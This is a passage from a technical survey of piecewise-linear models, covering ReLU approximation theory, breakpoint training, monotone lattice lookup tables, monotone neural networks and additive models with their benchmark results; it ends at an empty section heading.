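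The network cannot adjust these 1,024 pieces independently. They all have slope 1,024 or −1,024, and changing one weight in the first layer affects every tooth. The repetition is nevertheless useful for some smooth functions. If Tₖ is the sawtooth after k layers, then on [0, 1]

x² = x − T₁(x)/4 − T₂(x)/16 − T₃(x)/64 − …

Stopping after k sawtooth terms gives exactly the linear interpolation of x² on 2^k equal cells, with a largest error of 4^(−k−1). A network with ten layers of three units can compute ten terms, with an error of about 2.4 × 10⁻⁷. Any explicit partition with linear formulas needs more than 700 cells to match this error, even with ideal breakpoints. Since xy = ((x + y)² − x² − y²)/2, deep networks can also approximate products, and therefore polynomials.

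These constructions use carefully chosen weights. For random weights, Goujon and colleagues prove under certain assumptions that the expected number of regions along a line grows at most in proportion to depth times width, not exponentially with depth. A later section covers region counts in trained networks.

### Smooth functions in general

Membership of Barron's class is a strong condition when the number of inputs, d, is large. A more traditional assumption is smoothness of order s, meaning roughly that the function has s bounded derivatives. Classical methods with n parameters then achieve an error of order n^(−s/d). Piecewise-linear interpolation on a grid achieves this rate only up to s = 2, because linear formulas cannot benefit from further smoothness.

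Adding inputs also makes approximation harder for networks. DeVore, Hanin and Petrova (2020), in *Neural Network Approximation*, review a theorem about any method that chooses n parameters for a target function and then computes an approximation from them. If both steps are continuous, the method's error over the whole class cannot decrease faster than n^(−s/d). At this rate, with s = 2 and ten inputs, halving the error takes 32 times as many parameters.

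Deep ReLU networks can reach an error of order n^(−2s/d), so halving the error in the same example takes only 5.7 times as many parameters. By the theorem, they can do this only if the weights are allowed to change discontinuously with the target function, so that two almost identical functions can receive very different weights. DeVore and colleagues describe this as better approximation with less numerical stability, and they list how to impose stability on parameter selection as an unsolved question. Networks with one hidden layer improve on classical methods by at most a logarithmic factor.

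*Optimal approximation of smooth functions by ReLU neural networks* settled in 2026 how far this gain can go when the weights have bounded size. Networks with width of order N and depth of order L can achieve an error of order

(N²L² log N)^(−s/d),

and a matching lower bound shows that no such networks can do better by more than a constant factor. Allowing weights to grow polynomially with the width does not help. A network of this shape has about N²L weights, so doubling the depth doubles the number of weights but quadruples N²L². Doubling the width quadruples both, apart from the logarithm, so the extra factor of 2 in the exponent comes from depth.

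The proof divides the cube into a regular grid of boxes, approximates the function in each box by a polynomial, and packs the coefficients into a network's weights as strings of digits. Some layers find the box that contains the input, others extract the right digits, and others evaluate the polynomial. To save space, the network stores only the differences between consecutive coefficients, with one digit for each, and reconstructs the coefficients from them. So the optimal network is a highly compressed table of coefficients on a predetermined grid. It is nearly unreadable, and its weights must jump as the target function changes because digits cannot change gradually.

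The same work also shows how the amount of data needed grows with the number of inputs. Given m noisy samples, a suitably sized network that nearly minimizes the training error has an expected squared error of order m^(−2s/(2s+d)), and no other method has a better worst-case rate over this class. For s = 2, reducing the squared error tenfold takes about 100 times as much data with four inputs and about 3,200 times as much with ten. Smoothness alone therefore does not make prediction practical with many inputs, whichever model one uses. In Barron's class, a bound on the squared error falls as C_f √((d/m) log m), so the exponent of m does not depend on the number of inputs.

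### Whether training finds good breakpoints

Approximation theorems show that good weights exist, but training still has to find them. Barron pointed out in 1993 that no algorithm was known to produce accurate networks for this class in time polynomial in the number of inputs. A best set of weights may not even exist. *Deep ReLU Networks Can Fail the Best Approximation Property* (2026) is about continuous target functions for which no network of a given architecture is the best, because another always comes slightly closer.

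Appella and colleagues directly tested the search for breakpoints on noise-free functions of one input. They trained a ReLU network with one hidden layer of 16 units for 50,000 steps with Adam, a standard gradient method. In the first test they used the default random starting weights, and in the second they required all the initial breakpoints to lie in the interval [0, 1].

| Target function | Squared error, default start | Squared error, breakpoints start inside |
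|---|---|---|
| sin(πx) | 3.9 × 10⁻³ | 4.8 × 10⁻⁶ |
| x^(2/3) | 2.6 × 10⁻⁵ | 2.3 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Short burst of oscillation near 0.75 | 8.5 × 10⁻³ | 8.2 × 10⁻³ |

During training, breakpoints crossed, merged and left the interval. They did not gather near 0 for x^(2/3), or near 0.75 for the burst, where they would have helped most. A model that always returned 0 would have a squared error of about 0.027 on the burst, so training removed only about 70% of that error. A standard error formula gives an error of about 1.3 × 10⁻⁶ for the best fit to sin(πx) on 15 equal cells, which is lower than either network's. Appella and colleagues found across their experiments that a spline with uniform fixed knots generally did better than a network trained in the ordinary way.

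In another test, a ReLU network trained much more slowly than a spline even when both had the same 64 well-placed breakpoints for a steep step function, leaving only the coefficients to fit. The condition number of the fitting equations was 6.3 × 10⁷ for the ReLU weights and 3.7 for the spline's vertex values. Appella and colleagues, who ran the test, also prove that the condition number for ReLU weights grows as the fourth power of the number of evenly spaced breakpoints.

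They then trained in two stages, first placing the knots with the equal-error rule and then fitting the values. With 64 knots, free-knot splines trained this way reached squared errors of around 10⁻¹⁰. A ReLU network did almost as well when the second stage fitted vertex values and converted them to ReLU weights at the end. This is good evidence that the network could represent an accurate solution but ordinary training failed to find it. Free knots were not enough on their own, since splines that fitted knots and values together by ordinary squared error did much worse than those trained in two stages, though better than networks trained the ordinary way.

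The two-stage method needs the target's second derivative, which is hard to estimate from noisy data. The networks in these experiments were also much smaller than those in common use. A network with thousands of units starts with many breakpoints spread over the data, so it depends less on moving each one to the right place. Appella and colleagues found large, erratic errors in a test with two hidden layers, but each layer had only five units, and they describe the comparison as preliminary.

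One reason creases end up in poor positions is that they can drift to where there are no data and then stop receiving gradient updates, according to *The Spectral Bias of Shallow Neural Network Learning* (2025). *Implicit Bias of SGD in Multivariate ReLU Networks* (2026) characterizes where creases end up in certain cases and finds that they may or may not pass through training points, but leaves their exact location for general data as an open problem.

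ReLU networks also take longer to learn fine detail. Rahaman and colleagues trained a network with six layers of 256 units on a sum of ten sine waves of different frequencies. It learned the low frequencies first, even when the high-frequency waves had larger amplitudes. A network with enough units to represent a narrow feature may still miss it if training stops early. After training, small random changes to the weights damaged the high frequencies more than the low ones.

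Local basis functions can help. In *Leveraging KANs for Expedient Training of Multichannel MLPs* (2025), replacing the ReLU basis with a local spline basis made training faster and more accurate. *Controlled Learning of Pointwise Nonlinearities in Neural-Network-Like Architectures* (2024) fixes more knots in place than the function should need and, like the Delaunay method, uses a penalty to remove unnecessary bends. This works well for functions of one input, where a thousand extra knots add little computation, but on a ten-dimensional grid it again requires billions of vertices.

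### Data near a low-dimensional surface

The approximation and regression rates above assume that inputs can fall anywhere in the cube, but in real data the inputs are often related. For example, ten sensors on a machine with two controls may give readings that lie close to a two-dimensional surface. A model then has to be accurate only near that surface.

If the data lie near a surface with fewer dimensions than the input space, a fixed partition can benefit greatly from having its vertices at the data points. The power-plant model had 5,725 vertices and four inputs. If that many points were spread evenly over a unit cube, each would occupy a cube of side 0.11 in four dimensions and 0.42 in ten. On a two-dimensional surface of unit area, each would occupy a square of side 0.013. The number of vertices needed for a given accuracy therefore depends mainly on the dimension of the surface, even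 if there are many more inputs.

If the surface is flat, the modeller can describe each point on it by two coordinates and triangulate in two dimensions. The partition is then small and easy to inspect, although each coordinate is a mixture of the original inputs. A curved surface is harder, because a triangulation in all ten dimensions still needs many simplices, some of which may connect separate folds of the surface. Coordinates that follow the curve must themselves be learned, and the resulting cells may have no simple meaning in terms of the inputs. If the data only lie near the surface, the remaining dimensions begin to matter again once the vertices are closer together than the scatter of the data around the surface.

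Rahaman and colleagues found that networks learn high frequencies more easily when the data lie on a low-dimensional surface with a more complex shape. One reason is that a simple function of all the inputs can vary rapidly along a winding surface. For example, if a curve crosses a ReLU unit's hyperplane ten times, that single unit can produce ten bends in the function along the curve.

Low-dimensional data are different from a function that varies in only a few directions. In the slanted-crease example, the data may fill all ten dimensions, but the output depends only on the average of the ten inputs. A network can learn that one direction, but placing vertices at the data points does not take advantage of it. If the data instead lie close to a flat two-dimensional surface and the function varies irregularly along it, a fixed triangulation can follow the variation with a manageable number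 of cells, and the network loses most of its advantage.

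## Lookup-table models with guaranteed monotonicity

A modeller often knows which way an input should affect the output before fitting a model. All else equal, a used car's estimated value should not rise with its mileage, and a loan applicant's score should not fall when income rises. A flexible model fitted to noisy data can break such a rule in parts of the input space. A monotonicity constraint prevents this by requiring that the output never falls when a chosen input rises and the others stay the same. If the output should fall, as with mileage, the modeller reverses the sign of the input.

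*Monotonic Calibrated Interpolated Look-Up Tables* (Gupta, Cotter and colleagues at Google, 2015) presents a model that enforces such rules through its stored values. A piecewise-linear function of one variable first rescales each input, and a small lookup table, or lattice, then combines the rescaled inputs. The table usually has two points per input, at 0 and 1, so ten inputs need 1,024 values, compared with 26 billion for the finer grid in the previous section.

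Engineers used to make lookup tables by fitting another model and sampling it at the grid points, which ignores the error that interpolation adds. Lattice regression instead chooses the table values that minimize the error of the interpolated output.

### Interpolating between four corners

Consider a table with two inputs, x and y, and the corner values f(0,0) = 0.1, f(1,0) = 0.4, f(0,1) = 0.3 and f(1,1) = 0.9.

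Multilinear interpolation gives each corner a weight that is a product with one factor per input. The factor for x is x if the corner lies at x = 1 and 1 − x if it lies at x = 0, and likewise for y. At (0.6, 0.5), the four corners have weights 0.2, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.3, so the output is

0.2 × 0.1 + 0.3 × 0.4 + 0.2 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.47.

Simplex interpolation cuts the square along the diagonal from (0,0) to (1,1) and uses barycentric weights in each triangle. The point (0.6, 0.5) lies in the triangle with corners (0,0), (1,0) and (1,1). Their weights are 1 − x = 0.4, x − y = 0.1 and y = 0.5, so the output is

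0.4 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.53.

| Method | Where | Formula |
|---|---|---|
| Multilinear | whole square | 0.1 + 0.3x + 0.2y + 0.3xy |
| Simplex | x ≥ y | 0.1 + 0.3x + 0.5y |
| Simplex | x ≤ y | 0.1 + 0.6x + 0.2y |

Only the simplex version is piecewise linear. The term xy curves the multilinear surface, although it stays straight along lines parallel to the axes.

With D inputs, simplex interpolation divides the box into D! simplices that share its long diagonal, as in the slanted-crease example. A program finds the right simplex by sorting the inputs. For (0.8, 0.2, 0.3), it starts at the corner (0,0,0) and raises the coordinates to 1 one at a time, from the largest input to the smallest, which gives the corners (1,0,0), (1,0,1) and (1,1,1). The weights of the four corners are the gaps between successive numbers in the list 1, 0.8, 0.3, 0.2, 0, which are 0.2, 0.5, 0.1 and 0.2.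 The simplex method uses D + 1 table values, while multilinear interpolation uses all 2^D. With 20 inputs, Gupta and colleagues measured 750 nanoseconds per prediction for the simplex method and about 12 milliseconds for the multilinear one.

They found little difference in accuracy, but the simplex method depends on the direction of the diagonal. They therefore recommend orienting the inputs so that the output rises with each one, which makes the diagonal follow the function's main direction of increase.

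### One inequality per edge

The simplex formulas in the table have slopes of 0.3 and 0.6 in x, which are the differences between corner values along the square's two horizontal edges (0.4 − 0.1 and 0.9 − 0.3). The slopes in y, 0.5 and 0.2, are the differences along the vertical edges. If no edge difference is negative, the function cannot decrease within either triangle as x or y increases, and because it is continuous, it cannot decrease across the diagonal either.

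Multilinear interpolation is monotonic exactly when the same four inequalities hold. Its slope in x is 0.3(1 − y) + 0.6y, a weighted average of the two horizontal edge differences, so it is nonnegative whenever both differences are. The inequalities are also necessary because the function equals the stored values at the corners. For example, lowering f(1,1) to 0.35 would make the output fall from 0.4 to 0.35 along the right-hand edge.

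The same argument works in any dimension. With ten inputs, the box has 3,628,800 simplices with ten slopes each, about 36 million slopes. But each slope is the difference along one edge of the box, and the box has only 10 × 2⁹ = 5,120 edges. Checking 5,120 inequalities on 1,024 stored values proves the rule for every point in the box. Inputs outside their range are set to the nearest endpoint, so the guarantee holds for all inputs.

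The same inequalities can be imposed during fitting. Each is linear in two table values, so the fitting problem remains convex if the loss and the penalty are convex. But the large number of constraints slows training. Gupta and colleagues needed about five hours to train a 16-input table on 20,000 examples, and most of that time was spent handling the constraints.

A person can also edit the table without losing the guarantee. After changing one value in a ten-input table, they need to recheck only the ten edges that meet at that corner. An edit has a less local effect than in the tent example, though, because the whole table is a single cell. With multilinear interpolation, every corner value affects every point inside the box. With simplex interpolation, a corner with five ones and five zeros affects only 1/252 of the volume, but the all-zeros and all-ones corners still affect all of it.

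### Calibrating each input

Two points per input are too few to represent some effects, such as one that levels off. The model therefore passes each input through a calibrator, a piecewise-linear function of one variable, before it reaches the table. The calibrator's breakpoints are fixed at quantiles of the data, and training adjusts its values there. Monotonicity again requires only that neighbouring values be in order, and a non-decreasing calibrator followed by a monotone table gives a monotone model.

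In a task that matched business listings, the calibrator for the distance between two businesses was roughly logarithmic, so an extra 100 metres mattered more when the businesses were close together than when they were far apart. For a categorical input such as country, the calibrator learns one number per category.

Calibration can make the table much smaller. Gupta and colleagues built models to score how well an advertisement matched a search query. Their model with calibrators had 57 parameters and was slightly more accurate than the one without them, which had 1,024.

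However, fitting the calibrators and table together is no longer a convex problem, and it also moves the partition. With simplex interpolation, cell borders lie where two calibrated inputs are equal, so their positions in the original input space change as the calibrators change. The cells remain explicit, but the partition is predetermined only if the modeller fixes the calibrators first.

### Results on Google's data

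Gupta and colleagues compared their models with linear models and random forests, which average many decision trees and have no monotonicity guarantee. The last three columns give test accuracy.

| Task | Training examples | Inputs | Table values | Linear | Random forest | Lattice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matching business listings | 8,000 | 9 | 1,728 | 66.6% | 81.2% | 81.9% |
| Matching ads to queries | 235,996 | 5 | 32 | 77.2% | 78.8% | 78.7% |
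| Deciding whether to display a page element | 20,000 | 16 | 65,536 | 54.6% | 61.3% | 63.0% |

The lattice was significantly better than the random forest on the display task, and the two did not differ significantly on the ads task. Accuracies are low partly because the business and display data are mostly examples chosen for their difficulty.

The display model had more than three table values per training example, which would normally make overfitting likely. Gupta and colleagues suggest that the monotonicity constraints on 15 of the 16 inputs helped prevent it. The business task gives more direct evidence, because removing the constraints there lowered accuracy by a statistically significant amount, from 81.9% to 81.4%.

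A fourth task combined the predictions of two existing systems, using 1.6 million training examples, 12 inputs and no monotonicity constraints. The lattice was 9.7 percentage points more accurate than the weaker system, compared with 9.3 for a random forest and 8.5 for a linear model.

The fifth task was to rank videos on YouTube, with 12 inputs, 531,441 table values and up to 400 million training pairs. Each pair was a video that a user clicked and one that the user passed over. The constraints lowered accuracy on held-out clicks by about half a percentage point. In live tests, however, the constrained model did better on measures of user engagement. Gupta and colleagues think this is because people can click only on videos that the old system already ranked highly. In their view, the unconstrained model fitted those videos more closely but fitted rarer kinds less well, and a live system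 must rank those too.

These results show that a monotone table can match a strong general-purpose method on problems with up to 16 inputs. The comparison did not include neural networks.

An engineer can look through all 32 values of the advertising model. Each value is the score for one combination of best and worst matches on the five inputs. The display model has 65,536 values, too many for a person to read, but a program can check the 491,520 inequalities that guarantee its monotonicity.

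### Many small tables

The number of table values doubles with each added input. Gupta and colleagues put the practical limit at not much more than 20 inputs, where a table has about a million values. *Fast and Flexible Monotonic Functions with Ensembles of Lattices* (Canini, Cotter and colleagues, 2016) avoids this growth by using a weighted sum of many small tables, each with only a few inputs. With 50 tables of five inputs each, the model needs 50 × 32 = 1,600 table values. The sum is monotone in an input if every table that uses the input is monotone in it and no table has a negative weight.

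However, inputs interact only if they share a table, so the choice of groups matters. An algorithm called Crystals first fits a 2 × 2 table to every pair of inputs and measures its torsion, the squared difference between the slopes of parallel edges. For the four-corner example, the torsion is (0.3 − 0.6)² = 0.09. A table with no interaction has zero torsion. Crystals then groups the inputs so that pairs with high torsion tend to share a table.

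On a standard data set for predicting whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year, an ensemble of 50 tables with five inputs each reached a test accuracy of 85.53%. A single monotone table reached 85.36%, a random forest 85.21% and an unconstrained table 84.96%. The random forest had by far the highest training accuracy, 90.56%, so it overfitted most.

If all the tables share the same calibrators, the ensemble equals one large table over all the inputs. In an example with 14 inputs, Canini and colleagues merged 300 nine-input tables, with 153,600 values in total, into one table with 16,384 values. This cut memory use and evaluation time by a factor of ten. It also made the model easy to interpret again, because each value in the merged table is the model's output at a known point. With 50 inputs, the merged table would have about 10¹⁵ values, so a reader has to add up the contributions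 of the separate tables instead.

### Deep lattice networks

*Deep Lattice Networks and Partial Monotonic Functions* (You, Ding and colleagues, 2017) describes a network that stacks calibrators and small tables in several layers. Linear layers between them form weighted sums of their inputs and so learn which combinations should enter each table. The weights cannot be negative for inputs that must have a monotone effect, so every layer, and therefore the whole network, is monotone in those inputs.

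You et al. compared six-layer networks with Crystals ensembles on four tasks with nine to 90 inputs. The networks did better on all four, but by small margins and with 1.8 to 41 times as many parameters. On the income data, for example, the network had a test accuracy of 86.08% with 40,549 parameters, compared with 85.87% and 3,360 parameters for the ensemble.

Stacking layers makes these models much less readable. In one model with 49 inputs, a linear layer forms 150 weighted sums that feed 30 five-input tables. Only 960 of the model's 27,903 parameters are table values, and each gives the response to an extreme combination of weighted sums, which doesn't correspond to known values of the original inputs. The first calibrators are still easy to plot, and a user still knows the direction of each constrained input's effect, but not its size.

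A deep lattice network with simplex interpolation is also piecewise linear, but its partition is implicit. Its pieces depend on how the inputs to every table are ordered, much as a ReLU network's pieces depend on which units are active. "Deep Lattice Networks and Partial Monotonic Functions" used multilinear interpolation in its experiments, so its models were curved, not piecewise linear.

### Making a ReLU network monotone

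The simplest way to make a ReLU network monotone is to forbid negative weights, so that each unit rises or stays level when its inputs rise. In *Advancing Constrained Monotonic Neural Networks*, Sartor, Sinigaglia and Susto (2025) explain that this is too restrictive because ReLU is convex, and adding or composing non-decreasing convex functions gives another convex function. The network can therefore represent an effect that grows steeper but not one that levels off.

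It cannot represent the four-corner example with simplex interpolation either. That function is concave, since it is the smaller of 0.1 + 0.3x + 0.5y and 0.1 + 0.6x + 0.2y at every point. A min-max network, which Sill introduced in 1998, can represent the function exactly. The network takes the maximum within each of several groups of linear formulas with non-negative slopes, then the minimum across the groups. This example needs only two groups of one formula each.

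Sartor and colleagues prove that ordinary ReLU units also suffice if all the weights are non-positive instead. An increase in the input changes sign an even number of times, so it never lowers the output. For example, 1 − ReLU(1 − x) has two negative weights and equals x up to 1, then stays at 1. Such networks can approximate any monotone function with four layers.

They can be hard to train, because many units may start switched off. Sartor and colleagues therefore propose a layer that computes

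W⁺ReLU(x) + W⁻ReLU(−x) + b,

where W⁺ contains the positive entries of an unrestricted weight matrix W, and W⁻ the negative ones. The first term rises with x because its weights are positive. The second rises because ReLU(−x) falls as x rises and its weights are negative. Any W gives a monotone layer, so standard training methods work without constraints.

Another option is to train an ordinary network and then prove that it is monotone. *Certified Monotonic Neural Networks* (2020) divides a deep ReLU network into two-layer blocks and verifies each block separately. The proof is a search over the units' on/off patterns, which can require a great deal of computation. It can also fail for a monotone network, because one block may reverse a decrease in another.

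A method that requires less computation is to penalize negative slopes at sampled points. *How to Incorporate Monotonicity in Deep Networks While Preserving Flexibility?* (2019) takes this approach and criticizes lattices as computationally expensive and rigid. The penalty leaves the architecture unchanged but does not guarantee monotonicity between or beyond the sampled points.

### Recent comparisons

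You et al. also tested ReLU networks with non-negative weights on two of their tasks. Deep lattice networks clearly beat them on both, with 65.26% accuracy compared with 62.88% on one. But those ReLU networks could represent only convex functions, and lattices have done less well against newer designs.

Sartor and colleagues compared their method with earlier ones on public data sets in 2025. Krasnov, Bertalanič and Fortuna published another comparison in *Monotonic Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks* (2026). Their model has a learned curve on every connection. Each coefficient of a curve equals the previous one plus a positive number, so the curve always rises.

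| Model | Year of comparison | COMPAS, accuracy | Loan Defaulter, accuracy | Blog Feedback, root mean squared error | Auto MPG, mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep lattice network | 2025 | 67.9% | 65.1% | 0.161 | 13.34 |
| Boosted trees (XGBoost) | 2025 | 68.5% | 63.7% | 0.176 | – |
| Certified network | 2025 | 68.8% | 65.2% | 0.159 | – |
| Sartor and colleagues' network | 2025 | 69.5% | 65.4% | 0.149 | 7.34 |
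| Crystals ensemble | 2026 | 66.3% | 65.0% | 0.164 | – |
| Krasnov and colleagues' network | 2026 | 69.6% | 65.5% | 0.154 | 6.7 |

The new networks beat both kinds of lattice on every data set with results, by 0.3 to 3.3 percentage points on the classification tasks. Krasnov and colleagues also fitted random monotone polynomials with six inputs. A hierarchical lattice had a squared error of 0.10, compared with 0.05 for their network and 0.02 for a smooth version of the min-max network. The same kind of network without the monotonicity constraint had an error of 16,063, which is an extreme example of how much a correct constraint can help.

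Some of the evidence is weaker than it looks in the table. According to *Learning Monotonic Probabilities with a Generative Cost Model* (2025), COMPAS, a data set on criminal reoffending, has 6,172 records, and Auto MPG, on cars' fuel consumption, has only 392. If a fifth of the COMPAS records form the test set, an accuracy near 69% has a standard error of about 1.3 percentage points. The XGBoost results are also identical in both comparisons, including the error margins, which suggests that at least some numbers come from earlier publications rather than new runs with equal tuning. Modern monotone networks seem at least as accurate as lattice ensembles and deep lattice networks on these benchmarks, and probably somewhat more so. None of these comparisons tests a single small table on a problem with few inputs, where lattices are easiest to read.

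Lattices do better in work from Google on predicting quantiles, such as the time within which 90% of deliveries will arrive. The 90% time must not be shorter than the 80% time, but a model that predicts both can get them in the wrong order. *Regularization Strategies for Quantile Regression* (Narayan, Wang and colleagues, 2021) makes the quantile an extra input to a deep lattice network and requires the output to rise with it. On four simulated problems, an unconstrained neural network violated the ordering at rates between 0.3% and 38%, and the lattice network never did. The lattice network also had the lower test loss on four real data sets, though a neural network with a built-in ordering guarantee was statistically as good on two of them. *Multi-Horizon Time Series Forecasting of non-parametric CDFs with Deep Lattice Networks* (2025) applies the same kind of model to forecasting whole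 probability distributions.

Credit-scoring practitioners mostly use gradient-boosted trees with monotonicity constraints rather than lattices or neural networks. *Learned Monotone Recurrent Features in Governed Credit Scoring* (2026) describes these trees as the de facto standard. Their output is piecewise constant, with jumps between pieces. *What's the Price of Monotonicity?* (2025) found that the constraints only modestly reduce such models' ability to rank borrowers by risk, but have a more pronounced effect on how well the predicted probabilities match actual default rates.

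### Convexity, slope and other rules

Many other rules become linear inequalities on a table's values. Gupta and colleagues mention limits on the output and on how far a new model may differ from an old one. With three or more points per input, a modeller can require the output to rise and then fall. *Global Optimization Networks* (2022) extends this rule to functions of several inputs with a single peak, and lists rules that make one input matter more than another.

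Bounding the slope is equally simple, because every slope of a table is an edge difference or an average of edge differences. Limiting those differences limits the slope everywhere. In the four-corner example, the output never changes faster than 0.6 per unit of x or 0.5 per unit of y. With calibrators, the bound is the table's bound multiplied by the calibrator's steepest slope.

A ReLU network's slope is bounded if each layer's slope is, since it cannot exceed the product of the layers' bounds. This product may be much larger than the network's true maximum slope, as it may be for deep lattice networks. Lipschitz monotonic networks use such a bound to guarantee monotonicity. If no slope of a network is below −L, adding L times each chosen input to the output makes it non-decreasing in those inputs. These networks scored 69.3% on COMPAS in both recent comparisons.

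ReLU networks have the advantage when a model must be convex in all inputs together. A ReLU network is convex if all weights after the first layer are non-negative, whatever the signs of the first-layer weights. With enough units, such networks can approximate any continuous convex function on a bounded domain.

For a two-point table with simplex interpolation, convexity requires f(0,0) + f(1,1) ≤ f(1,0) + f(0,1) on every square face. For ten inputs, this gives 11,520 linear inequalities. A program can easily check them, but they exclude many convex functions. For example, (x + y)² is convex, but its corner values of 0, 1, 1 and 4 violate the inequality because 0 + 4 > 1 + 1. Interpolating them creates a ridge along the diagonal, where the true function curves upward. A finer grid with the same diagonals makes the ridges smaller but does not remove them. Multilinear interpolation is even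 more restrictive, because a two-point table is then convex only if it is linear, with no interactions between inputs.

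## Additive models with fixed breakpoints

Lookup tables and triangulations over all the inputs become unmanageable somewhere between ten and 20 inputs. The most common way to keep an explicit partition beyond that point is to give each input its own curve and add the curves:

f(x) = c + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + f_d(x_d).

Statisticians call this a generalized additive model, or GAM. If every curve is piecewise linear and the modeller fixes its breakpoints in advance, the whole function is piecewise linear on a fixed partition. The calibrators in the previous section are curves of the same kind, but their outputs go into a lookup table, whereas an additive model sums the outputs of its curves.

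### 200 values instead of 10²⁰

With 20 inputs and ten breakpoints per input, counting both ends of the range, the model has 200 values, while a full grid on the same breakpoints has 10²⁰. Only 181 of the 200 values are free, because raising one whole curve by 1 and lowering another by 1 leaves every prediction unchanged. Modellers usually remove this ambiguity by making each curve average zero over the training data and storing one separate constant.

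The partition still has 9²⁰ boxes, or about 12 quintillion, because each interior breakpoint creates a flat border across the entire input space, perpendicular to one axis. The slope in each input depends only on which of its nine intervals contains the value, so a list of 180 slopes covers every box. A sum of linear functions is linear, so the function is linear inside each box without dividing the box into simplices.

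Each prediction is a weighted sum of at most 40 of the 200 values, so fitting them by least squares is a convex problem. The model is monotone in an input exactly when that input's values never decrease, or never increase, from one breakpoint to the next.

The same function can be written as a ReLU network with one hidden layer of 180 units, each with a single input and a fixed threshold. Its creases are therefore all perpendicular to an axis.

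For yes-or-no predictions, the curves usually add up to the log-odds, the natural logarithm of the ratio of the probability of "yes" to the probability of "no". This sum is piecewise linear, but the probability is not. Adding 1 to the sum raises a probability of 50% to 73%, but a probability of 1% to only 2.7%.

### Why addition cannot produce a product

In an additive model, the effect of changing one input is the same whatever the other inputs are. For two inputs this means that

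f(1,1) − f(1,0) − f(0,1) + f(0,0) = 0,

because each curve value appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. For the product x₁x₂, the same expression equals 1. The errors at the four corners have to make up the difference, so at least one of them is 0.25 or more, however many breakpoints the curves have. The function x₁/2 + x₂/2 − 1/4 achieves this minimum.

How much this limitation matters depends on the range of the inputs. If both inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the best additive approximation accounts for 86% of the product's variance. If they are spread evenly between −1 and 1, the best additive approximation is the constant 0, which accounts for none of it. The function max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 1) has a slanted crease and takes one ReLU unit. It equals the product at the corners of the unit square, so an additive model cannot represent it exactly either.

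Changing the scale of the output sometimes helps. For positive inputs, log(x₁x₂) = log x₁ + log x₂, so an additive model can predict the logarithm of the product exactly. A more general remedy is to add surfaces for pairs of inputs, which gives a GA²M. Twenty inputs form 190 pairs, and a 10 × 10 grid for every pair would take 19,000 values, which is manageable. In practice, the fitting procedure selects only the most useful pairs.

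A surface is harder to read than a curve. In *BAM*, Koike (2026) argues that the pairwise surfaces learned by common methods have such irregular contours that practitioners cannot meaningfully check them against what they know. Koike's alternative restricts each surface to a simple asymmetric bump. On six benchmarks, it was about as accurate as standard GAMs and nearly as accurate as GA²Ms.

### Straight segments, steps and splines

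Explainable boosting machines (EBMs), among the best-known additive models today, use step functions rather than sloped segments. An EBM builds each curve by summing many small decision trees that split on one input at a time. Each tree's output is constant between splits, so the sum is a step function. The model divides each input's range into bins, often up to 256, and stores one score per bin.

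A step function needs many values to follow a gradual trend. Approximating a straight rise from 0 to 1 to within 0.01 takes 50 steps, while a linear segment needs only its two end values. Steps are better for real thresholds, such as an age at which people become eligible for a benefit, because a continuous piecewise-linear curve can be very steep but cannot jump. However, steps can also put a jump where none belongs, giving two nearly identical people noticeably different predictions.

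Kolmogorov-Arnold networks, which appeared in the previous section in a monotone version, also consist of one-input curves. The curves are usually splines, made of polynomial pieces that join smoothly. With a single layer and one output, such a network is an additive model. With more layers, it applies new curves to sums of earlier ones, so it is no longer limited to additive functions. For example, two layers can compute a product, because a product can be built from squares and sums, as in the earlier construction for deep ReLU networks. Kolmogorov and Arnold proved in the 1950s that sums and one-input functions suffice to represent any continuous function on a box, although the one-input functions required can be extremely irregular.

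This gain in expressiveness makes the model harder to interpret. A first-layer curve shows how the model transforms an actual input, such as age, while a second-layer curve shows how it transforms a sum of those transformed inputs, which usually has no name or unit. Even if straight segments replaced the polynomials, the second layer's breakpoints would lie along bent surfaces in the original input space, and those surfaces would move as the first-layer curves changed. The partition would therefore be implicit, as in a deep lattice network.

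### Adding a neural network to the curves

Another way past the limits of addition is to keep the curves and let a neural network supply the rest. Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *An interpretable neural network model through piecewise linear approximation*, describe a model of the form

c + f₁(x₁) + … + f_d(x_d) + N(x₁, …, x_d),

where N is a network that receives all the inputs. Each curve has equally spaced breakpoints, and its parameters are the rises and falls between neighbouring ones. Training adjusts the curves and the network together by gradient descent. The curves start from a least-squares fit without the network, while the network starts from random weights.

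Guo and colleagues tested the model with five intervals per curve on four public data sets. The tasks were to predict bicycle rentals (17,379 records), responses to a bank's marketing (40,787), spam emails (4,601) and the skill of video-game players (3,302). The last three columns below give the area under the curve (AUC), which is the probability that the model scores a random positive case above a random negative one.

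| Model | Bicycles, mean squared error | Bank, AUC | Spam, AUC | Skill, AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Additive model | 0.215 | 0.856 | 0.923 | 0.811 |
| Additive model with pairs | 0.101 | 0.902 | 0.959 | 0.856 |
| Network alone | 0.071 | 0.929 | 0.966 | 0.864 |
| Curves plus network | 0.068 | 0.938 | 0.978 | 0.877 |

The comparison does not include the same piecewise-linear curves without the network. The nearest substitute is the additive model in the first row, whose curves can take more complex shapes. It performed much worse than the hybrid on all four data sets, which suggests that interactions matter in each of them. Pairwise surfaces closed 56% to 78% of this gap. The hybrid was slightly better than the network alone on the three classification tasks, but the difference on the bicycle data was well within the variation between runs.

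The hybrid's curves are a less reliable guide to each input's effect than an additive model's curves, because the network also receives every input and can learn any part of its individual effect. Adding a function g(x₁) to the curve for x₁ and subtracting it from the network's output leaves the predictions unchanged. So an input can affect the prediction even if its curve is flat, and the prediction may not rise with an input whose curve rises.

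Simulations by Guo and colleagues show that this happens in practice. They generated data from known curves plus some interactions and compared the least-squares start with a random one. With 20,000 samples and five intervals, the average errors were almost the same, 0.307 and 0.309. But in an example with 20 inputs and 15,000 samples, the curves were close to the true ones only with the least-squares start. Misleading curves therefore can't be detected from accuracy alone. The number of intervals also made little difference to accuracy. In a simulation with ten inputs, replacing 20 intervals per curve with a single straight line raised the error only from 0.266 to 0.268, presumably because the network supplied the missing bends.

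The hybrid's curves are best read as a summary that accompanies a black box. Finding the total effect of an input still requires analysing the network.

### Physicians editing risk curves

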